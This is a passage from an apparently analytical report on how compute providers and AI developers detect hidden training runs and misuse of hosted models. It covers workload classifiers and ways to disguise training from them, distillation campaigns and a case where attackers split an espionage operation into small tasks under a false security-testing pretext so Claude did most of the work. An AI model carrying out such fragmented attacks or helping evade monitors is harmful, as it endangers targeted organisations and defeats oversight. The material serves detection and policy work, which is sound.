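*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" to check how much computing power cloud providers supply. A provider would collect its records of which machines each customer had, apply the formula above to each job, add up the results for each customer and compare the total with the hours it billed. It would report the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries who exceed a certain number of chip-hours per quarter.

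Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the remote access rule existed and had in mind a possible limit on the FLOP that foreign cloud providers could sell to customers outside the United States. The same records would show whether an operator had stayed within the capacity limit that the government chose instead. But two reports a year are too few to stop a 60-day training run, which could start and finish between them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and acknowledge that they would probably need a system for providers to share information, like the one banks use against fraud.

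Antitrust law may restrict competing companies from sharing customer information. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A provider could use it to learn that a customer close to a threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere. This works only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers. A customer who rents through a different shell company at each provider would produce no match, so a provider can't add up a customer's computing until it knows who owns the accounts.

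### What training looks like from outside

A provider might recognize training from the work its chips do. During training, the chips run examples through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change (the backward pass), and then change them (the optimizer update). Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

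Heim and Egan list signs that a provider could use to recognize large training runs without looking at code or data. One is the kind of cluster the customer orders. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between all of them, whereas a company that runs a finished model can spread many copies over several data centers, each on a small group of chips. Another sign is network traffic. Chips in training exchange a lot of data with one another and little with the outside world, while a popular chatbot sends a steady stream of short answers to many internet addresses. Its traffic may also fall while its users are asleep.

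Power draw can also indicate a large training run, because all the chips compute together and then exchange results, which makes the power rise and fall about once a second. The chips also have built-in counters for measures such as how busy they are, how much memory they use and how much data they send.

None of these signs is unique to training. A company might use a finished model to summarize ten million old documents, with no outside users and no quiet hours at night. The traffic from this job would look more like training than a chatbot's traffic does, although the connections between chips would probably be less busy than in training.

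Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use this information. The provider would first list the kinds of cluster it rents out that are powerful enough for frontier training, which may be only a few. It would then run known jobs on each kind, record the readings, and use them to build an automatic classifier. When a customer rented such a cluster, the provider would ask what it was for, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and look further if the two disagreed or the classifier's result was uncertain.

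### How accurate the classifiers are

Heim and colleagues report that early classifiers, trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT, reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They doubt that commercial providers could match this, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A 5 percent error rate might also be too high if every mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

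Rahman and Tajdari tested a much wider range of work in 2026. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centers. They recorded nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and trained a classifier to detect whether the chip was training a model. The jobs that weren't training included running language models, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and it labeled other work as training 3.06 percent of the time.

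These figures are for 30-second stretches of work, and an hour has 120 of them, so an innocent customer would cause three or four false alarms an hour if the mistakes were random. They probably aren't, because some kinds of work resemble training more than others. Most customers would then cause hardly any false alarms, while a few with unusual software would cause them all day.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips down, mixing training with other work and imitating cryptocurrency mining. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the new disguises, and it then detected every disguise it had been trained on. In the hardest test, someone who knew how an earlier version worked designed disguises the classifier had not seen, and it detected 43 to 87 percent. It did better on jobs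 that used several chips, up to eight, detecting at least 99.6 percent, partly because traffic between chips is hard to disguise. That is encouraging for detecting frontier training, though eight chips is far fewer than 48,000.

A provider cannot always trust chip readings, because a customer who rents a bare-metal machine controls its operating system and could send readings recorded during a harmless job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses putting meters in a protected part of the chip. These could report how much work a customer did, and what kind, without exposing the customer's code or data.

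A provider can also measure a chip's power use from outside the chip, where the customer's software can't alter the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip updates the model's weights.

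Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways to disguise training, each new to the classifier. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of them. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power and changes only a small set of added numbers, and hid the short updates among long periods of running the model. The classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of this training. The researchers then added a rule to detect the brief drop in power, which raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

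Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole facility. The method tracks the once-a-second cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without one. A fairly ordinary meter that takes two or more readings a second would be enough. But the researchers used only simulated power data, and they assumed that one training run used most of the facility's power. A cloud data center with hundreds of customers would have no such job, so a provider would probably have to measure each customer's racks separately.

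### Comparing a customer with its own past

The experiments above test whether a chip is training a model, but a provider monitoring an account needs to know whether the customer is still doing the work it described. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method for checking this. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by an H200 while it did only permitted work (running a small language model or sitting idle), then looked for readings that differed from those recordings. The method needs no examples of training, so it can detect training disguised in ways nobody has thought of yet.

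Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training within ordinary use of the model. When the recordings were complete, the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor performed poorly when the recordings were incomplete. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle. When he left out the stage in which the model reads a prompt, the monitor flagged that stage every time. Real customers change their software often, and each update might require new recordings. Without them, the provider could get many alarms caused only by a new version of a chatbot.

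A dishonest customer could also spoil the recordings by training a model while the provider made them. The monitor sets its alarm level from 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds, made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A provider therefore can't assume that a customer's first weeks are a safe baseline, since Larkmoor could have started training on its first day and called it "protein modeling".

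### Why the signals may get weaker

Most of the ordinary training in these experiments used the traditional method, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer updates the model to make good answers more likely. While the model attempts the problems, the chips run it as they would for a chatbot. If a chip spends nine minutes generating answers and one minute updating the model, a classifier could easily mistake the whole job for ordinary use.

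The developer could even rent the chips that generate answers from one provider and the chips that update the model from another. The first provider's classifier would correctly identify its chips as running a finished model, even though the provider was hosting most of a training run. To detect this, the provider would need to know where the answers went, which better sensors wouldn't show.

Splitting a training run across several sites hides its total size and the constant traffic one would expect between its parts, but the chips at each site still do backward passes and optimizer updates. A provider with a good classifier could therefore recognize the work as training without knowing that it was part of a larger run.

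Customers who disguise their training make it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut the speed of training by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the only kind of disguise that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the monitor still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

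The cost of disguising work would matter a lot for frontier training runs. If a disguise doubles the computing needed, a $350 million run costs $700 million, and the extra chip-hours appear on the provider's bills. Doubling the cost of a $2,000 job is no obstacle. A government might also be willing to pay to disguise a large job. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered such opponents and thought it would be difficult to classify their work by power draw.

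Scher and Thiergart instead favor making the change of use impractical. A provider could sell groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough to send a chatbot's text, but too slow for the much larger exchanges of data normally needed to train a model across groups. A customer that wanted to start training a large model would have to order a different cluster, which would reveal the change to the provider. Each group could still train a smaller model by itself, with about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year if its chips were H100s. Training methods that need little communication would also make the slow connections less of a barrier.

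### Encrypted computing

Some customers don't want their provider to be able to see their work. Confidential computing hides code and data from whoever runs the machine by keeping them in a protected area of the processor. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, and cloud providers increasingly offer it. Hospitals and banks have obvious reasons to use it, so a provider shouldn't treat a customer's use of it as suspicious in itself.

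Encryption only partly limits what a provider can monitor. The provider still has its billing records and can measure power draw and the volume of traffic between machines. It might lose readings from inside the protected area, and it would be unable to look at the code even if the law required it to.

The same technology might eventually help providers. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use the protected area to prove one fact about its work, such as which data it trained on or how its model did in a safety test, while keeping the rest secret. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

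### Purpose

Suppose Larkmoor trains a model on 2,000 chips for a month to design enzymes for laundry detergent, and the next month trains another on the same chips to design toxins. The bills would be identical. If the models were the same size, the power draw and traffic would be too, because the chips would perform the same operations on different numbers. Even a perfect workload classifier would label both months as model training.

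The provider can check whether a customer's computing work fits its business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking customers to declare what they will use the computing for, and having an auditor check this against company registers, annual reports and other public documents. They say unusually high use by a biology lab, for example, could be a red flag. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because a capable adversary could set up or buy a company whose business would explain the computing. Larkmoor would pass this check because it has real scientists and a real product.

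Proofs from a protected area of the chip might establish that Larkmoor had trained on a certain file of protein sequences. The provider would still need a biologist to judge what a model trained on that file could do, and the biologist couldn't tell what Larkmoor's staff intended to do with the model. A provider that hosts a model has more evidence because users' requests pass through its systems, but an IaaS customer never has to put its intentions in writing.

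### Hard cases

Suppose a Toronto start-up that makes software for searching legal documents rents 64 H100s, then raises $80 million and increases its order to 640. The provider sees the tenfold rise at once. In a month at 40 percent utilization, 640 chips perform about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well under 1 percent of a frontier run. Their capacity of 10.1 million TPP is below the remote access limit, even if the new investors turn out to control the company from Shanghai. The provider can tell from news of the funding how the start-up can afford the chips, but not what they are for. If the start-up had said that it only ran finished models, and the chips now showed the one-second cycle of training, the provider could reasonably ask why. The start-up is probably training its own legal model, as investors often want. If the order later rose tenfold again, to 6,400 chips, the start-up could reach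 10^26 FLOP in about 15 months.

A weather institute that rents 2,000 H100s for six weeks to simulate the climate could look to a provider much like a customer training an AI model. The order is for a large, tightly connected cluster, the chips run day and night, and hardly any data leaves the cluster. Climate software also divides the atmosphere into blocks, calculates a short step of time for each block, and then exchanges results between neighboring blocks, so its power draw may rise and fall in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that such a cycle can set off their detector even if no AI is involved, because the detector responds to the rhythm.

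*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) lists climate simulation among the jobs that a provider can't tell from AI training by power draw alone, and notes that nobody had published false-alarm rates for such methods. Rahman and Tajdari partly filled that gap in June with 65 runs of scientific computing, but they used several chip readings as well as power, and their examples were fairly simple calculations rather than full climate models. The provider could look at which chips exchange data, since climate software mostly passes data between neighboring chips while training combines results from the whole cluster. It could also ask the institute, which can probably point to a published research plan. The FLOP formula would be misleading here, because many simulations use higher-precision numbers than AI does, and an H100 processes those far more slowly than its peak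 of 989 trillion operations a second.

Finally, suppose one of Larkmoor's scientists downloads a free language model and spends 48 hours fine-tuning it on the company's usual eight-chip server. At 40 percent utilization, this takes about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. The job uses 384 of the 1,600 chip-hours that Larkmoor rents in a normal month and costs about $1,500 at $4 per chip-hour, so the monthly bill may not change. A classifier might recognize the job as training, although short updates of this kind were the hardest to detect in both studies (Gargiulo and Kulp; Rahman and Tajdari). The provider's readings would be the same whether the scientist was teaching the model the company's laboratory terms or removing its refusals to discuss dangerous toxins.

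## Misuse signals in accounts that use hosted models

If Larkmoor's scientist had asked a hosted model about toxins instead of fine-tuning a free model on a rented server, the provider would have received the questions and its software could have checked them. Such questions are the best evidence of purpose that any provider has, but they aren't proof. An enzyme company may ask about a toxin because it wants an enzyme that breaks the toxin down.

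Ansari notes that monitoring each request directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs, and that the law on request monitoring is less developed than the technology.

### When a model runs in another company's cloud

If Larkmoor uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, AWS has the customer records and Anthropic has the expertise on misuse. An attacker could send half of a job through a key stolen from Larkmoor on Bedrock and the other half through an account with Anthropic, so that each company would see only half of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fake accounts that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms.

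Anthropic says its data-retention policies for its most capable models apply on every platform that offers them, but the platforms don't all support the same checks. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page on its scheme for vetted security specialists, says the scheme normally requires people to review what automatic systems flag. Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so only organizations exempt from data retention can join through Bedrock. On Google's platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

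Applicants who use Claude through a cloud company must also link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. This lets Anthropic connect the two identities, but ordinary cloud customers have no reason to link their accounts.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that checks requests and answers for signs of a particular harm and can stop a request immediately. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic's Fable 5 can block questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

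One blocked request is weak evidence of misuse, and Larkmoor's scientists would probably cause a few in a normal month, so the provider also has to combine what it learns about each account over time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, listed the attack techniques in it, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could do.

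Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Suppose a beginner experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working program that spreads between computers. The account might get 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 20 for possible damage. Multiplying these would give 0 and the account would be overlooked, while adding them gives 50 and brings it to someone's attention. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

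Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The type of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had broken into had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts in the study. Anthropic had already banned every account studied, so the scores don't show how many honest security testers, who also practice moving through networks, would score just as high. The scores can still help a provider decide which attackers to investigate first.

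Summaries can also limit how much customer text people read, because an investigator can start with a page about the account instead of a thousand conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an OpenAI system designed to show the company's staff even less. In this system, called Private Safety Processing, software examines related requests together, and staff learn only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

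Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, using clues such as shared payment methods, matching traffic patterns and common internet addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization so that it can act against them together, because an operator can quickly replace a single banned account.

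The provider can then block requests, ask for identification or close the accounts. Anthropic may require an identity check when it finds signs of unauthorized resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

### One request compared with a pattern

In its February report on copying, Anthropic gave an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, use real data and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers might send such a prompt, and a classifier that examined prompts one at a time would have found nothing wrong with it. The prompt became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

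A provider can also make too much of one alarming request. If a Larkmoor scientist asks once how a toxin affects nerves, the most likely explanation is curiosity or a paper the scientist has just read. But the provider has reason to ask about the account if questions about making toxins more stable replace its usual work on detergents for three weeks. To notice that change, the provider needs some record of how the account was used before.

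Misuse is harder to detect when a key is stolen, because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news organizations and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners'. The monthly totals for such an account might look like a busy month for the customer, so the provider has to identify the requests that don't fit with the rest.

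### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

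The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the plan connecting them was in the attackers' software, which Claude had no access to. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, with people intervening mainly to approve important decisions.

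The duration of the activity finally triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several a second, faster than a person could type. Speed alone would have been weak evidence, since many honest customers also run Claude through automated programs. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

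Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first attack, so it is unclear how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. It also doesn't publish its evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. Its description of the method is more informative than the attribution because it explains why checks on individual requests failed. Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it had used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

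*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same campaign as an example of how outsiders can get more from a model by building software around it. A developer can't anticipate all such software when it tests a model before release, so the paper recommends exploring ways to monitor models after release as well.

### Campaigns to copy a model

Developers often make a cheaper version of their own model by training a smaller model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. A competitor that collects enough answers can use the same method to copy abilities that took someone else years to develop.

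In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Technical details in the requests it linked to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

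The campaigns grew, and in September Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July by people affiliated with Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

Dividing Anthropic's September figures by the number of accounts shows how ordinary each account could look:

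| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

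Some accounts were presumably much busier than these averages. Still, a twelve-person company like Larkmoor could easily send 280 requests a day, and one person could send six in a morning. A per-account volume limit low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would catch almost everyone else too, so the provider has to find what the accounts have in common and count their traffic together.

The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. However, Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns in February, and that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Fortune (2026) covered the dispute over whether some of this activity is standard industry practice.

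It is also debatable whether copying a model belongs with cyberattacks and weapons work. Anthropic argues that it does, because a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says its research found that copying can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If Anthropic is right, copying is an indirect safety problem, since someone would still have to misuse the copy. Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to stop copying in any case.

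### A biology platform that came back

A single serious request can be enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading the immune system. Such work can help in developing vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked every related exchange, but investigators still looked further because the application described civilian researchers while placing the work at a military institute.

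They traced the request to a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of prompts. But the platform's developers had built it with Claude through other accounts, and this work revealed a good deal about their customers.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the connections and told the authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. The developer also set up the platform to send biology questions to other companies' less restrictive models. Anthropic could still ban accounts when it found them, but it could not control the other models'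 responses.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. Because it withheld the names of the country and institute, outsiders can't check whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic believed. The operator's quick return is more straightforward evidence, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its bans failed.

### Accounts with special permission

Classifiers block some legitimate work, so developers give vetted customers more freedom. OpenAI gives the example of a request for code that exploits a known flaw in web software. The standard GPT-5.5 flags the request or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. The same model writes a demonstration of the attack if the user is a verified security specialist.

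Anthropic's scheme for security specialists has three levels. Individuals and companies can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analyzing malware. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number. Red-team applicants must also prove they do this work, for example with professional accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks.

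Approval can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon. This speed helps real researchers but leaves little time for checking, so the provider depends more on what it sees after approval.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one successful applicant, limits the special access to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access if the customer uses it for anything else. Companies need separate approval to use it to serve their own clients. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. If a company using Anthropic's developer console has too many users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within its limit.

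OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for authorized attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI forbids resale or use by outside customers at either level. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI can withdraw approval if the user removes the last suitable key or turns off the required security settings. The user must then fix the settings, pass the identity check again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, then asked them to verify themselves again.

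Strict log-in rules make sense because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, so an accidentally published key should soon become useless.

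These rules focus on who logs in and what the customer does, so they would not reveal a buyout like Larkmoor's, after which the same people keep doing the same work.

Approval programs are starting to cover biology too. Forrester reported in June that Anthropic was offering its more powerful Mythos 5 model to approved biology researchers, among others. After its investigations, Anthropic concluded that such programs were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Users approved for security work still face the usual biology restrictions.

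### Text that providers don't keep or may not read

Many business customers have a zero data retention clause in their contracts, which requires the provider to delete prompts and answers once it has processed them. Hospitals, banks and law firms may need this to meet their confidentiality duties. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with earlier requests.

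Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that serious misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a provider has to store data long enough to connect them. Forrester noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models under this rule.

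A thirty-day window would also leave the provider with only about a third of the text at any time if an attacker spread a job evenly over three months. Keeping the account's risk scores for longer than the text would give the provider some record of the earlier activity.

OpenAI announced its alternative in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic then moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software searches a moving window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen keys. Anthropic planned to make this broadly available in the fall and to let eligible customers use Fable without retention until then.

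Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse, since the warning would tell it what the monitoring had found. With OpenAI's system, OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each alert, so it can act against a dishonest customer, but its staff would have to decide without reading the text. An honest customer can appeal by sharing evidence. If a customer refuses to share it, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the customer is hiding an attack or protecting its patients' records.

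Keeping the text also exposes people who never agreed to its being kept. While investigating the copying campaigns, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. These requests included passwords, company plans and police surveillance data from users who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic used this material to document the campaigns and publicly described some of it. A company with confidential clients could reasonably prefer that its provider keep nothing.

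Access to a user's conversations doesn't always reveal their intent. Two of the biology accounts that Anthropic closed in May belonged to researchers studying venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Its classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The same research could produce a painkiller or a poison, and Anthropic couldn't be sure from the conversations what the researchers intended. It closed the accounts because they were in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, a rule that wouldn't have applied to the same researchers in the United States.

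## Which signals justify an enhanced review

In an ordinary month, Larkmoor could log in from a conference abroad, hire a new office manager, change banks, double its use of chips and have a few questions about toxins blocked. If each of these events triggered an enhanced review, the provider would spend a lot of time investigating an honest enzyme company, and it has thousands of other customers. It therefore has to decide in advance which signals justify an enhanced review.

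A red flag is a fact or pattern that suggests possible misuse. It becomes a trigger only if the provider's written procedure requires an enhanced review in response. A finding is the reviewer's conclusion after examining the evidence. Larkmoor's growth from eight chips to 2,000 is a red flag, and it is also a trigger if the procedure requires a review after any tenfold increase. The finding might be that Larkmoor raised money and is training the protein model it described to its investors. A provider that treated the red flag as a finding would close the account without asking why Larkmoor's use had grown.

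### Red flags in the 2024 cloud proposal

In the 2024 cloud proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce defines a red flag as a "pattern, practice, or specific activity" that indicates possible malicious cyber activity. Section 7.306 gives three categories:

- **Suspicious identity evidence.** A customer might submit a passport with an altered photo, or one that another customer has already used.
- **Suspicious or anomalous activity on an account.** The stranger with Larkmoor's key, sending a burst of requests at four in the morning, would belong here.
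- **Notice from someone else.** Customers, victims of identity theft, the police or others may report fraud, a stolen account or a newly discovered security flaw.

The first category mostly applies when a customer opens an account, although a bad document can also turn up in a later check. The second applies to changes, since a provider has to know what activity is normal before it can call any anomalous. A notice from someone else can arrive at any time. None of the categories mentions a new owner, so the sale of Larkmoor to a holding company would not clearly fit any of them. The department offers the categories only as examples, so a provider could add one for ownership.

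These red flags belong to an optional part of the proposal, under which a provider that set up a program to deter abuse could ask the department to excuse it from the identity checks at sign-up. The provider would choose its own red flags, based on the kinds of account it offers and the attacks it has experienced, and keep them up to date. It could respond to a red flag by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, closing the account or calling the police. It could also decide that no response was warranted, so a red flag would not have to start a review.

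### The government's list for advanced chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for companies that sell or ship advanced AI chips. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) calls the list illustrative and says the government seemed to want stricter voluntary checks, backed by a threat of enforcement. BIS wrote the guidance mainly for firms that supply data centers, but a data center can check its own customers for many of the same red flags.

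| Red flag (shortened) | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1. Received no advanced chips before October 2022 | At opening |
| 2. Received some before then and significantly more afterwards | After a change |
| 3. Gives only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | At opening |
| 4. Has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other one | At opening |
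| 5. Installation address unknown, or headquarters or parent unknown or undisclosed | At opening, or later |
| 6. Recipient is in a business that wouldn't need many chips, such as freight forwarding | At opening |
| 7. Shares an address with a listed party, or has a similar one | At opening, or later |
| 8. End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | At opening |
| 9. Purchaser's address is in a country that requires a license | At opening, or later |
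| 10. Data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips | At opening |
| 11. Cloud provider can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China | At opening, or later |

Only the second item describes a change by definition. Arnold & Porter points out that companies would have to monitor their transactions over time to notice it. Four others can become true of an existing customer, for example if the government puts one of Larkmoor's neighbors on the Entity List.

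The United States first restricted these chips in October 2022, and a buyer that appeared soon afterwards might have been buying for someone who no longer could. That inference has weakened with time because the first item now applies to many honest start-ups. A company founded in 2024, for example, could not have received chips before October 2022.

If a data center lacks the electricity to run 5,000 chips, someone probably plans to use them elsewhere. BIS therefore recommends a written statement from the data center, and preferably a visit or an independent audit. BIS also asks cloud providers to vouch for their users, which is hard for those that sell through resellers.

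BIS also says that data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserve additional scrutiny, because they could supply enough computing power to train AI models for companies from countries of concern. If an eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, 10 megawatts can power about 8,000 chips. The later remote access rule has a threshold of about 758 chips, so a data center far below 10 megawatts may still need a license.

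### False alarms among 100,000 accounts

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 20 are malicious. It has a signal that catches 90 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest, which sounds excellent. The signal will flag

20 × 0.90 = 18 malicious accounts

99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 innocent accounts

Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged accounts are malicious, because there are far more innocent accounts that the signal can flag by mistake. Overlooking this is a common error called base-rate neglect, and INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, warns banks about it. If 200 accounts were malicious instead of 20, about 15 percent of the accounts flagged by the same signal would be malicious.

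The provider could wait for a second signal before starting a review. Say this one catches 60 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If it is independent of the first, the accounts with both signals will include

18 × 0.60 ≈ 11 malicious accounts

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 innocent accounts

Reviewers now have 31 accounts to examine instead of 1,018, and about a third of the 31 are malicious. But the provider misses nine malicious accounts, up from two.

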